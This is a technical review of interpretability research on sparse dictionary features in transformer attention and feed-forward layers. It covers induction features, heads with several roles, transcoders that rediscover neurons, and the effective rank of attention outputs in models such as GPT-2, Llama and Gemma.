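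To test sensitivity, they searched a million tokens for places where the rule matched but the feature did not activate, and found 68. They read all 68 and judged that "board" was not a sensible prediction in any of them, often because the text contained a stronger case of induction for another token.

The team also tested two other explanations. If the feature detected induction in general, it should have fired throughout a repeating random sequence, but it fired only where "board" was about to be repeated. If it only represented "board" as the likely next word, it should have fired after a sentence about a student running her fingernails down "a chalk". It did not, although the model confidently predicted "board". It did fire when the sentence mentioned a chalkboard earlier.

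As expected, removing the feature raised the loss mainly where "board" was the next token. These places accounted for 82% of the total increase. One induction head, the seventh in the layer, produced nearly all of the feature's activity. For strong activations, earlier "board" tokens accounted for over 99.9% of the variance.

The team found 586 features in which this head had a share of at least 0.6, about 5% of the live features in the dictionary. They checked whether each feature was inactive before the first appearance of the token it promotes and active before later appearances. By this test, 450 of the 586 behaved like induction features, compared with 3 of 500 features in which the head had a share below 0.1.

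If the model has an induction feature for every token in its vocabulary of about 50,000, a dictionary of 16,000 features can't hold them all. Induction features could then take up much of the attention dictionary and lower its overall match with a feed-forward dictionary, even if the remaining features in the two were much the same.

### Are induction features unique to attention?

Kissane and colleagues conjectured that induction features are specific to attention layers, because they knew of none in earlier feed-forward dictionaries. This is weak evidence, because the feed-forward dictionary they cited, by Bricken and colleagues, came from a single-layer model. The usual induction mechanism needs heads in two different layers, so that model is very unlikely to have had induction features of this kind anywhere.

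There is also a reason to doubt the conjecture. A feed-forward layer can't detect a repetition by itself, but it can respond to what attention has written. If it responds to information in the residual stream that "board" is next, a dictionary trained on its output might contain a feature that fires in exactly the same places as the attention feature.

Later evidence on this is only indirect. *Progress on Attention* (Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), an update from the AI company Anthropic, describes adding attention features to graphs that trace a model's computation. The graphs already contained features from cross-layer transcoders, which predict feed-forward outputs. The attention features helped less than the team had hoped, because they were often similar to the transcoder features or easy to guess from them. This suggests that many attention features are closely related to feed-forward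 features. But the update doesn't report whether induction features are among them, and the team asks readers to treat the results as preliminary.

The check that separated 450 induction features from the controls uses only a feature's activations and the token it promotes, so a simple, direct test would be to run it on a feed-forward dictionary from the same layer.

### Heads with several jobs

For each of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 Small, Kissane and colleagues inspected the ten features in which that head had the largest share. In the first four layers, these were mostly features for single tokens and pairs of tokens. From layer 4 to layer 9 the features became more abstract, and some were for phrases that give reasons or express distances in time and space. In the last layer, the features were mostly grammatical again.

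All ten features were closely related in only 14 heads. The team concluded that at least 90% of the heads have several unrelated roles. Another eight heads had only one or two features that didn't fit, and counting them as single-purpose would lower the estimate to about 85%. The result also depends on how broadly one describes a role. Every top feature of one head in layer 5 tracked the context, but the annotator classed the head as mixed because the contexts were unrelated. On the other hand, ten features is a small sample, so a head that looked single-purpose may have had other roles.

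The team confirmed one case without using a dictionary. The features of a head in layer 10 suggested that it both copied digits and completed web addresses. On both tasks, removing this head raised the loss more than removing any other head in the layer.

They also used the features to distinguish two induction heads in layer 5 that had seemed redundant. One mostly performs induction when at least two tokens match, completing "A B C ... A B" with C, while the other does so after a single matching token. To check this, they replaced the repeated "A" with a random token in real examples of the longer pattern. The first head's average attention to the token that induction would predict fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while the second head's stayed at 0.43.

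If most heads do several jobs, results about individual heads need careful interpretation. A head that maps countries to capitals probably does other things too, and removing the head removes all of its functions.

### A signal about the word "and"

Dictionaries can also show what one head passes to another. In a well-known example, a sentence first mentions a shopping trip by "John and Mary" and then breaks off after "John gave a bottle of milk to". GPT-2 Small completes it with "Mary". Wang and colleagues had earlier identified the heads responsible. Some detect that "John" occurs twice, others pass this on to the end of the sentence, and a last group attends to "Mary" and copies it. The heads also pass along some information about position, but Wang and colleagues could not determine exactly what it was.

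Kissane and colleagues removed the features of the layer 5 dictionary one at a time at the second "John". Hundreds of features fired there in at least one prompt, but removing a feature clearly reduced the model's preference for the right name in only three cases. All three features responded to a repeated token that had earlier appeared next to "and", so the missing information seemed to be whether the repeated name had come before or after "and".

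The team tested this idea on the attention outputs themselves by replacing the outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with outputs from other prompts. When they changed all the names and added filler text in two places but left the repeated name on the same side of "and", the model kept 93% of its preference for the right name, measured relative to setting those outputs to zero. When they changed only "and" to "alongside", the model kept 43%. With other substitutes for "and", the figure ranged from 29% for "including" to 68% for "plus".

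This is strong evidence that these features represent a relation between positions that the model uses. The evidence covers only part of the computation, because the dictionaries for several later layers, where the final copying happens, reconstructed the outputs too poorly for the team to study them.

### Features spread over several heads

The "Which" feature needs at least three heads, and most heads contribute to several features. The attention superposition hypothesis is that, throughout the model, the basic units of attention are spread over several heads and each head takes part in several units. Similarly, a feed-forward neuron is thought to take part in many features.

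He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, tried to separate the units by replacing each attention layer with a much larger and sparser one. Their method, Low-Rank Sparse Attention or Lorsa, gives the new layer thousands of small heads, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. The activation of small head $u$ at position $i$ is

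$$z_i^{u} = \sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}^{u}\,(x_j\cdot r_u)$$

where $r_u$ is the direction it reads and $a_{ij}^u$ are its own attention weights. At each position the layer keeps only the heads with the largest activations, multiplies each activation by that head's output direction and adds up the results. In training, the new layer learns to predict the output of the original one. For Llama-3.1-8B, He and colleagues replaced the 32 heads in each layer with about 32,000, of which 128 are active at a time.

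The small heads include induction heads for particular tokens, and some for last names and Italian text. In Pythia-160M, an induction head for the word "you" corresponds about equally to two of the original heads. About a quarter of the units He and colleagues found were spread over several original heads.

They also found heads for arithmetic in Llama-3.1-8B. For "36+62=", three heads carry the first number to the end of the prompt. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so only 36 fits all three.

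He et al. compared Lorsa's heads with features from attention dictionaries of the same size, using automated scores of how easy each unit was to explain. Lorsa did better in 6 of 24 comparisons and worse in 3, with no clear difference in the rest. Most of Lorsa's heads and most of the dictionaries' features never became active. Lorsa's heads are also not fully independent, because groups of 64 or 128 share query and key weights.

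Jermyn and colleagues took a different route to the same problem with multitoken transcoders. These keep the model's own attention weights $a_{ij}^h$ and let each feature combine them in fixed proportions:

$$g_u(i) = \sum_{j\le i} A_{ij}^{u}\, f_u(x_j), \qquad A_{ij}^{u} = \sum_h c_{u,h}\,a_{ij}^{h}$$

Here $f_u(x_j)$ is the feature's activation at the source token, $c_{u,h}$ is how much the feature relies on head $h$, and $g_u(i)$ is its activation at the destination. Because the two activations are separate, researchers can see both where a feature's information comes from and where it goes. An ordinary attention dictionary directly shows only the destination.

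The team trained these transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. When they restricted each feature to one head, the transcoder usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error, and the features were harder to interpret. They considered this moderate evidence for attention superposition. In another experiment, a single dictionary trained on two layers together needed about half as many active features as two separate dictionaries. Some features may therefore not belong to any single attention layer.

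Some features in these transcoders attend only to the current token, even when the transcoder has to predict just the attention output. Jermyn and colleagues interpret them as local computation by attention heads. Such features were much more common when the transcoder also had to account for the feed-forward layer, which is some evidence that the two layer types differ in degree.

### Why a head attends where it does

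A dictionary trained on attention outputs contains features for the information that attention heads moved to a position. These features don't explain why a head attended to one token rather than another, which can be a serious gap. Jermyn and colleagues point out that a model may answer a multiple-choice question by attending to the correct option and copying it. In that case, the main thing to explain is how the model chooses which option to attend to.

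The choice depends on queries and keys, and features can help to explain it. Suppose we write the vectors at the current position $i$ and the source position $j$ as sums of dictionary features with decoder directions $v_p$ and $v_r$. Leaving out constants, reconstruction errors and the scaling factor, the attention score becomes

$$(x_iW_Q)\cdot(x_jW_K) \approx \sum_{p,r} f_p(x_i)\,f_r(x_j)\;(v_pW_Q)\cdot(v_rW_K)$$

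Each term in the sum belongs to a pair of features, one on the query side and one on the key side. Kissane and colleagues applied this idea to one route through the John and Mary example and found that eight pairs explained 62% of the variance in the score for the second name. The query-side features were mostly the ones about "and" they had already found. The pairs raised attention to the name after "and" when the repeated name had come before "and", and lowered it when the repeated name had come after.

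*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* by Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) builds explanations of this kind into larger graphs of a model's computation. Other researchers look for small subspaces instead of dictionary features. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* by Franco and Crovella (2025) identifies low-dimensional features that link what a model writes at one token to where a head attends. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* finds interpretable subspaces for categories of meaning and for binding (which items in a text belong together).

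Jermyn and colleagues tried to learn matching pairs of query and key features directly. In almost every version, roughly a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the learned features' effect. Many of these were more complex than repeating a token, and included induction on surnames and on syllables in words that start with C or K. The features did not reproduce the original attention patterns accurately, so the result does not show that attention does little besides induction. The team suspects that each pair needs more than one dimension.

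### Rules for single heads

Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, turn these feature pairs into written rules. They trained a separate dictionary of 2,048 features for each head in GPT-2 Small. To explain an output feature, they look for key features that would activate it if the head attended to them, and for query features that make the head attend there. With $e$ as the output feature's encoder vector, the two scores are

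$$\text{value}(r) = (v_rW_V)\cdot e, \qquad \text{attention}(p,r) = (v_pW_Q)\cdot(v_rW_K)$$

When both values are high, the feature follows a skip-gram rule, firing when one token appears somewhere before another. One first-layer feature fires on "then" when "If" appears earlier in the text.

An absence rule describes what stops a feature from firing. Another first-layer feature fires on "com" after "://", at the end of a web address, but fires weakly or not at all if the address contains "twitter". From "com", the head attends more strongly to "twitter" than to "://" (0.097 against 0.079), but "twitter" contributes almost nothing to the feature (−0.007 against 0.119). Because attention weights sum to one, attention to "twitter" reduces attention to "://". Someone who looks only at the texts that activate the feature most would probably never notice this effect.

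In a counting rule, the feature depends on how often a token has occurred. Suppose a head gives equal scores to a marker at the start of the text and to every "games", and attends to nothing else. One "games" gets half the attention, two together get two thirds, and three get three quarters. Friedman and colleagues found a first-layer feature that responds more strongly when "games" is repeated, but they give only a few examples of such rules.

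Friedman and colleagues tested the skip-gram rules by using them to predict whether a feature is active. Precision is the share of predicted activations that are real, and recall is the share of real activations that the rules predict. Both varied with the number of rules, and the researchers plot them as curves without highlighting a single figure. They report that around 100 rules describe a majority of the features well. Choosing rules by their measured effect on the feature gave higher recall with few rules than choosing them by weights alone, but lower precision. The rules did worse in higher layers.

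The test was also fairly easy. It used the strongest activations as positive examples and random text as negative ones, so it rarely included text that seemed to match the feature but didn't activate it. Absence rules matter for exactly that kind of text, and these rules seem to be common. The paper reports them in a majority of features overall. For the first layer, it reports them in over a quarter of features in one place and over a third in another.

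### What the next attention layer reads

Attention layers can only use what earlier layers have written to the residual stream. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) ask which residual-stream features the next attention layer uses. They multiply each feature's decoder direction by the query and key matrices of every head in that layer, then calculate, without needing any text, how much attention each feature would give to every other one.

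A feature is called a query specialist if, in at least one head, more than 95% of its attention would go to ten features. A key hub is a feature that would receive, on average, over 25% of the attention from the ten features that attend to it most. Both kinds appeared at every depth of Gemma-2 2B, Gemma-2 9B and Llama-3.1-8B.

The calculation produces artificial attention weights because it treats features one at a time, while a real token has many active features. To test its predictions, the researchers removed some of the features while the model read real text. As a control, they removed other features of similar size that were active at the same position. Removing a query specialist changed attention more than removing its control in 93% to 100% of pairs, depending on the set of tests. For key hubs, the range was 88% to 98%.

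In both Gemma models, the features most involved in attention tended not to promote any clear group of tokens. Researchers often name features by looking at the words they promote, which would miss much of what these features do. In the early layers of Llama, however, features that recognise particular input tokens could be more involved in attention than the rest. Liu and Deng studied residual-stream features, which may come from either layer type, so their results describe what attention reads but not which layer wrote it.

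### Relations, local mixing and facts

Most feature families in attention outputs are relational, but nearly all of these relational families involve relations between positions in the text. Knowledge relations such as "capital of" are much harder to find.

| Family | Example | Kind of feature |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | "board" is next because "blackboard" appeared earlier | Relation between positions |
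| Duplicate token | This token has occurred before | Relation between positions |
| Name mover or suppression | Raises or lowers the score of an earlier token | Relation between positions |
| Local context | Inside a question that starts with "Which" | Local mixing |
| N-gram | "half" after "two and a" | Local mixing |
| High-level context | The text is about pets | Topic |
| Successor | "17" after "16" | Knowledge relation applied to an earlier token |

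Of these features, successor features come closest to a knowledge relation. The "16" is in the text, but the model learned in training that 17 comes next. The same kind of head can turn "Monday" into "Tuesday".

None of the families consists of facts about people or places, even though tests of attention weights have found heads that map countries to their capitals. This may be because researchers identified the families from fairly small samples of features, mostly from GPT-2 Small and a two-layer model. Larger models store more facts, and their attention dictionaries may contain different features.

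Factual features could also go unrecognised. If a feature fires after "France" and promotes "Paris" and "French", an annotator might reasonably label it "texts about France". It would look much like the pets feature, which can read "dog" and promote "canine", a link the model also had to learn. He and colleagues list a small head automatically labelled "Apple Inc. and products", which might just track a topic or might supply the names of products that the text hasn't mentioned.

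Tracing features to their source tokens would help distinguish induction features from factual ones. An induction feature promotes a token that is already in the text, while a factual feature can promote one that isn't. But the source token alone doesn't show which layer supplied the fact.

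## What features do dictionaries trained on feed-forward layers contain?

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues published the best-known early dictionaries for a feed-forward layer, which they trained on the 512 neurons of a one-layer model. Single neurons in this layer were hard to interpret. For example, one responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

The dictionary features are much more specific. Some fire on a script or a code, such as Arabic, Hebrew, DNA sequences or base64 (a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters). Many are token-in-context features, which fire on a particular token only in a certain kind of text. One fires on "the" in mathematical writing and raises the probability of words like "denominator". A larger dictionary has over a hundred features that respond mainly to "the" in different contexts. Other features predict the rest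 of a phrase, such as the "19" in "COVID-19".

Wider dictionaries split these features more finely. The dictionary with 512 features had one for base64, the one with 4,096 had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more. One of the three puzzled the researchers until they noticed that it fires on base64 strings that encode readable text.

### Evidence for one feature

Bricken and colleagues examined a few features closely, including the one for Arabic script. To test it, they needed a measure of how Arabic a string $s$ is that didn't depend on the feature itself. They used

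$$\log \frac{P(s \mid \text{Arabic script})}{P(s)}$$

which is positive when $s$ is more likely in Arabic script than in the training data as a whole.

One feature fires mostly on Arabic script, which makes up 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active but only 0.13% of the training tokens. That share rises from 25% where the feature is barely active to 98% where it is strongly active. The feature does not fire on some Arabic text, including the prefix "al-", but another feature fires there.

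The feature makes the model more likely to predict Arabic characters when active, and removing it makes the model worse at predicting them. A sparse autoencoder is trained only on activations, not on the model's predictions, so these effects are separate evidence that the model uses the feature.

No single neuron matches the Arabic feature. The researchers looked at the 20 texts that most activate each neuron, and across all the neurons, only one of these texts contained Arabic. The feature's decoder direction has coefficients of magnitude 0.1 or more on 27 neurons. The neuron whose activity is most similar to the feature's responds to a mixture of non-English languages.

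They also trained a second model from a different random start. Its dictionary had a feature whose activity correlated at 0.91 with the original feature's. Across features, the median correlation with the best match in the other model was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

### Context that attention has already supplied

The word "the" looks the same in a mathematics paper and in a novel. A feed-forward layer can only distinguish the two uses if attention has already brought in information from earlier words. The DNA feature depends on earlier tokens in the same way. A token such as "CAT" is ambiguous, and the feature sometimes does not activate on the first few tokens of a DNA sequence.

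Many features in this feed-forward layer therefore resemble the context features in attention dictionaries. Bricken and colleagues note that attention alone could in principle predict the "19" in "COVID-19", but the model also uses the feed-forward layer.

The feed-forward layer can add a feature that is active only when two others are both present. Suppose the vector at "the" contains 1 unit of a direction for "the" and 1 unit of a direction for mathematical text. A neuron that adds the two and subtracts 1.5 before the ReLU outputs 0.5. If either is missing, the neuron outputs zero. The combination is new, but the layer got the information about mathematics from attention.

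Training dictionaries on the feed-forward layers of deeper models was harder. Cunningham and colleagues had "mixed success" because many features were dead outside the early layers. In a dictionary with twice as many features as neurons, fewer than half the features might be active enough to interpret.

### Tracing a feature to its inputs

A transcoder, which predicts a feed-forward layer's output from its input, helps to separate what the layer received from what it added. Write $e_k$ for a feature's encoder vector and $v_k$ for its decoder direction. If the attention weights are held fixed, the contribution that reaches feature $k$ at position $i$ from position $j$ through one head is

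$$a_{ij}\,(x_j W_{OV})\cdot e_k$$

Dunefsky and colleagues also multiply $e_k$ by the model's embedding matrix to see which tokens would activate the feature directly. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, the top tokens included "owsky", "zyk" and "chenko", which suggests the feature responds to Polish and other Eastern European surnames.

They tested the method by trying to work out what randomly chosen features do without reading the texts that activate them. One feature, from the ninth of the model's 12 layers, fired at position 37 in the text they traced. First-layer features for semicolons contributed strongly at that position. Attention heads brought in contributions from an opening-bracket feature at position 31, a surname feature at position 35 and a year feature at position 36.

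Dunefsky and colleagues guessed, before looking at the texts, that the feature fires on semicolons inside citations. They then found examples such as "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)". The feed-forward layer recognises the pattern, but only after attention has moved information about most of its parts to the semicolon.

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (October 2026), Shabalin and Piotrowski asked Gemma 3 4B to translate the Russian word for "red". Three neurons in layer 22 were active on the Russian word, but none represented only "red". One also responds to "transparent", another to colour words in general, and the third to tokens that sound alike, such as "ted" and "teddy".

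One of the researchers' own transcoders had features whose strongest activations were all on "red". They could approximate the decoder direction of one such feature by combining the output vectors of four neurons:

$$v_{\text{red}} \approx 0.68\,w_1 + 0.38\,w_2 + 0.15\,w_3 + 0.09\,w_4$$

Here $w_1$ belongs to the neuron that also responds to "transparent" and $w_2$ to the neuron for colours. The combination has a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the feature, compared with 0.73 for the first neuron alone. We would expect this if the layer held "red" in superposition. However, the Gemma Scope transcoders had only features that closely matched the individual neurons, so the result depends on the transcoder. The researchers call their evidence weak.

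### Features that are really neurons

"Red" is an exception in their paper, which mostly argues that transcoders rediscover neurons. The neurons in recent models are slightly more complicated than the ones described so far. Each has two input vectors, $p_u$ and $q_u$, and its activation is

$$n_u = \sigma(x\cdot p_u)\,(x\cdot q_u)$$

where $\sigma$ is a smooth function similar to ReLU. When $x \cdot p_u$ is large and positive, $\sigma$ barely changes it, so the activation is roughly the product of the two dot products. It is strongly positive when both are large and positive, and strongly negative when the second is large and negative. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore count each neuron as two units. The effective encoders are $q_u + p_u$ and $q_u - p_u$, and the corresponding output vectors are $w_u$ and $-w_u$.

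A neuron feature is a transcoder feature that matches one of these units at both ends:

$$\cos(e_k,\, q_u \pm p_u) > \tau \quad\text{and}\quad \cos(v_k,\, \pm w_u) > \tau$$

The threshold $\tau$ is 0.6 or 0.7, depending on the analysis. In most of the transcoders examined, the features that meet the threshold form a distinct cluster, so the definition is not just an arbitrary cut-off.

They counted neuron features in 13 open transcoders. They also traced next-token predictions on up to 200 short texts per model. They call the 25 most influential features per token a circuit, and they counted the neuron features in each circuit. The table gives percentages for five of the models.

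| Model | Dictionary, second half of layers | Active features, first half | Active features, second half | Circuit features, first third | Circuit features, last third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 3.6 | 27 | 48 | 16 | 45 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 7.2 | 22 | 53 | 15 | 56 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 10.7 | 12 | 43 | 16 | 66 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 17.7 | 22 | 55 | 15 | 72 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 9.4 | 46 | 55 | 22 | 53 |

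The circuit figures use a looser threshold of 0.6 and the others use 0.7, so the columns aren't directly comparable. Neuron features are a small part of each dictionary, but they fire far more often than the rest. In the second half of the model, they made up 14% to 59% of the active features, and more than half in seven of the 13 transcoders. In the last third of the layers, they made up at least about 38% of the circuit features in all nine transcoders tested.

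In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, neuron features typically fired about a third as often as the neurons they matched, so they are not exact copies. Such a feature may pick out the cases in which its neuron is easiest to interpret.

### Neurons as a baseline

If so many features are neurons, the neurons themselves might be able to replace a transcoder. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons at each token and set the others to zero. This worked less well than a transcoder until they added a trained linear map to correct each layer's output. The model's predictions then stayed closer to the original than with transcoders, although the reconstruction of the feed-forward outputs was still worse. The comparison is biased towards the neurons, because the linear map was trained partly to match the original predictions, while the transcoders had no further training.

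Single neurons also did at least as well as single transcoder features at detecting properties of text across 113 tasks, but much worse at detecting specific word pairs, such as "social security". For 1,500 such pairs in Gemma 3 4B, the best transcoder feature's strongest example contained the right pair 75.6% of the time, compared with 0% for the best neuron. In Qwen 3 4B, the transcoder scored only 21.7%, and a transcoder with a different training objective scored 2.6%.

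Neurons are also less consistent than transcoder features. Their strongest activations are about as easy to interpret, but their weaker ones cover a wider mixture of meanings.

### Are the other features real?

Shabalin and Piotrowski doubt that dictionaries can undo superposition within a single feed-forward layer. One reason comes from comparing the Jacobians of the layer and its transcoder. A Jacobian is a matrix that describes how each output changes when each input changes slightly. In Gemma 3 4B, the two Jacobians had a cosine similarity of about 0.3. Neuron features alone reached the same 0.3, while all the other features together reached only about 0.05. The other features help to reconstruct outputs, but they capture little of how the layer turns inputs into outputs.

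Another reason is that, in the paper's two feed-forward output dictionaries that differed only in their random seed, 83.4% of the neuron features reappeared (by a slightly looser definition suited to autoencoders), compared with 1.2% of the other features.

This pattern is weaker for some transcoders. In a JumpReLU transcoder with about 262,000 features, about 67,000 recurred across seeds, but only about 13,000 of those were neuron features. The researchers don't explain the other recurring features, which fit poorly with their abstract's claim that only neuron features correspond stably to something in the layer.

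In their study of addition, they found 87 transcoder features in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B that write to a subspace used for adding numbers. Removing the 63 that closely matched neurons lowered accuracy from 94.3% to 75.2%. Removing only the other 24 had no noticeable effect, and the researchers suspect those features are artifacts of training. But removing all 87 lowered accuracy to 30.6%, which is hard to explain if the 24 do nothing.

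Bricken and colleagues' Arabic feature clearly does not match any single neuron, and their result can also be correct. Their layer has only 512 neurons, which may be too few for each script to have its own, while every feed-forward layer in Gemma 3 4B has 10,240.

### What a dictionary says about storage

A neuron feature is good evidence about what a feed-forward layer stores, because its encoder and decoder vectors match the input and output weights of a neuron in the layer. It corresponds to one of Geva and colleagues' key-value memories. A feature that matches no neuron might be a real combination of neurons, as "red" may be, or an artifact of the transcoder's training, so its appearance in a dictionary is not enough to show that the layer stores it.

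*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* reports that most transcoder features have no similar counterpart in the original layer. This is compatible with the finding that neuron features account for about half of the activity, because the first result counts features in the dictionary and the second measures how often they fire. A survey that gives every feature equal weight would mostly describe features that are rarely active and often fail to reappear when the dictionary is retrained with a new seed.

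Standard interpretability scores don't identify the real features either. In the same paper, a Gemma 2 2B dictionary scored 0.846 on a test of recognising properties of text, the model's neurons scored 0.827, and a model with random weights scored 0.798.

### How many of the features are factual?

Nobody seems to have published a count of factual features in a feed-forward dictionary, whether the features were labeled by people or automatically. Existing surveys sort features in other ways.

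The closest evidence is a small test by Dunefsky and colleagues, who examined 50 random transcoder features from layer 15 of Pythia-410M and found 41 interpretable. Six of those seemed to fire on a single token regardless of context. The other 35 responded to context or to more than one token, but the researchers didn't record how many supplied facts.

Two more recent labelling schemes have no category for facts. *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (2026) uses GPT-4 to label features as semantic, syntactic, lexical, related to prediction, or other. Two graduate students independently labelled 500 features and disagreed on 14% of them. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) automatically sorts 1,000 features into meaning and surface form, and counts named entities as surface form. A feature that fires only on "France" and promotes "Paris" could count as a surface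 feature, because the labelling uses where it fires but not what it promotes.

One benchmark tests knowledge about entities by measuring whether editing features can change one attribute, such as Japan's capital, while leaving others, such as its continent, unchanged. In *Transformer Key-Value Memories*, edits to the dictionary's features at one middle layer changed the intended attribute with a probability of only 0.002. This is weak evidence against factual features in that dictionary, since the model may store the same information in other layers.

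Apparently factual features are easy to find. Bricken and colleagues list features for Australia and Canada that promote the names of places in those countries. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses transcoder features to trace how Gemma 2 2B processes 100 two-step prompts about capitals, where the expected intermediate step is a state or country. For example, a model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas would have to identify Texas before answering Austin.

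Such examples don't show how common each kind of feature is. Prompts about capitals are likely to activate features related to capitals, even if those features are rare in the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues say they chose Arabic, DNA and similar features for close study because they were easy to analyse. If only 1% of the features in a dictionary of 262,144 were factual, there would still be about 2,600 of them, more than enough to supply a paper's examples.

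The share would also depend on the dictionary's width, because a wider one might split a single feature for a country into several for its cities, politicians and sports teams. Some features, such as the Australia feature, would still be hard to classify as a fact or a topic, as they are in attention dictionaries.

Researchers could check a random sample of live features to estimate what share promote correct information that is missing from the text. A sample of 400 would give this share to within about five percentage points. Researchers could report the result both per feature and weighted by activity, then apply the same rules to an attention dictionary.

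## Do the two layer types write into separate subspaces?

If attention and feed-forward layers wrote to separate dimensions of the residual stream, their features would have to point in different directions. Researchers can check for this directly in the layers' outputs, without training a sparse autoencoder. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) found that attention outputs use about 60% of the available dimensions, compared with about 90% for feed-forward outputs. These percentages don't show whether the two layer types use the same dimensions.

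### Effective rank

A layer can use some directions a lot and others hardly at all, so counting its dimensions takes some care. Suppose we collect a layer's outputs for $n$ tokens in a matrix with $n$ rows and $d$ columns, and subtract the average output from each row. A standard calculation, the singular value decomposition, finds $d$ directions at right angles to one another and orders them by how much the outputs vary along each. The singular value $\sigma_k$ is proportional to the standard deviation along direction $k$. Effective rank converts these values into shares and takes the exponential of their entropy:

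$$p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}, \qquad \text{erank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big)$$

If four singular values are equal, each share is 0.25, the entropy is $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ and the effective rank is 4. If the values are instead 12, 2, 1 and 1, the shares are 0.75, 0.125, 0.0625 and 0.0625. The entropy is then $0.216 + 0.260 + 0.173 + 0.173 = 0.822$, and the effective rank is $e^{0.822} \approx 2.28$, or 57% of the maximum. The effective rank is lower even though the outputs still vary in all four directions, because it measures how evenly the variation is spread across them.

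Other measures give very different figures. Stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest square, is $150/144 = 1.04$ for the uneven set. *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (Ramasinghe, Thalaiyasingam and colleagues, 2026) reports stable ranks for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model of about 0.1% of the maximum for queries and keys and 0.5% for values. These figures don't contradict the 60%, because queries, keys and values are intermediate steps inside the attention layer, not its output.

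### How many dimensions does each layer type use?

Wang and colleagues recorded 10 million vectors at each site. Their main results come from layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, a middle layer, on text from SlimPajama. The effective rank of the attention output averaged 2,523, or 62% of the maximum ($d = 4{,}096$), and varied little across five different samples. For feed-forward outputs and the residual stream, it was around 90% of the maximum. They found a similar gap in other layers, in GPT-2, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B, and on other text such as code and scientific papers.

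They also list the effective ranks for some further combinations of model and text, all from middle layers:

| Model | Text | Attention output | Feed-forward output | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | SlimPajama | 515 | 703 | 656 |
| Pythia-160M | SlimPajama | 434 | 594 | 662 |
| Pythia-2.8B | SlimPajama | 1,670 | 2,252 | 2,327 |
| Qwen3-4B | SlimPajama | 1,122 | 1,485 | 990 |
| Qwen3-8B | Code | 2,410 | 3,495 | 2,000 |
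| Qwen3-8B | Chinese text | 2,356 | 3,558 | 3,140 |

In every row, the attention output's effective rank is 66% to 76% of the feed-forward output's. The residual stream is less consistent, and in two of the Qwen3 rows its effective rank is lower than the attention output's, although it contains the outputs of both layer types. This can happen if a few directions are strong enough to dominate the shares, like the 12 in the example above.

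Wang and colleagues also replaced each output with its projection onto its $n$ strongest directions and increased $n$ until the model recovered 99% of the loss. This took 39.1% of the directions for the attention output, 95.3% for the feed-forward output and 96.9% for the residual stream.

These percentages depend on the standard for deciding how many directions are enough. Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, trained a small feed-forward network on modular addition, where sums wrap around as on a clock. At one point in training, the network kept 99% of its accuracy with only 65 of the 128 directions in a weight matrix, but keeping its outputs within 10% of their original values took 122. The attention figure of 39.1% might also rise under a stricter test, or it could fall if researchers chose directions by their effect on predictions instead of by how much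 the outputs vary along them.

### Why attention outputs are narrower

The attention output is $O = ZW_O$, where $Z$ contains the concatenated head outputs. Its variance along a unit vector $e$ therefore has two factors:

$$\text{Var}(Oe) = \text{Var}(Z\hat v)\,\lVert v\rVert^2, \qquad v = W_O e, \quad \hat v = v/\lVert v\rVert$$

The variance of the attention output in each direction depends on how much variance the heads supply and how much $W_O$ stretches or shrinks it. If the heads supply a variance of 4 in two directions, and $W_O$ leaves one unchanged and scales the other by 0.1, the output variances are 4 and 0.04. Wang and colleagues found that $W_O$ accounts for much of the decline in variance among the weaker directions, so the attention output has its variance concentrated in fewer directions than the concatenated head outputs that many attention dictionaries use.

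They also suggest overlap between heads as an explanation. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 heads of width 128 in each layer, which together can write to at most $32 \times 128 = 4{,}096$ dimensions, the width of the residual stream. Each dimension that two heads share lowers the total by one. Some sharing is likely if features are spread over several heads, as the attention superposition hypothesis holds.

This explanation has only weak independent support. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) compares the subspaces that different heads write to and finds their overlap close to, or slightly above, that of random matrices. *Flag Varieties* (Xiao, Sui and Ruan, 2026) reports much more overlap than chance in GPT-2 Small and Llama-3.2-1B, but it uses the query weights, which determine what a head reads rather than what it writes.

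Some of the compression may not come from training. In Mehendale and Chopra's experiments, a random matrix started with an effective rank of 114.6 out of a possible 128, while a product of two random matrices started at only 92.7. Multiplying the head outputs by even a random $W_O$ could therefore make their singular values less even. A feed-forward layer's output matrix has several times as many rows as columns, and random matrices of that shape tend to have more even singular values than square ones. Measuring an untrained transformer would show how much of the gap between the layer types these effects explain.

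### Dead features

The narrowness of attention outputs may help explain why their dictionaries have so many dead features. Wang and colleagues counted the features that never fired over 10 million tokens in the Llama Scope dictionaries with about 32,000 features each. They found more dead features at the sites with a lower effective rank, which were the attention outputs at every layer and the feed-forward outputs in the last two layers.

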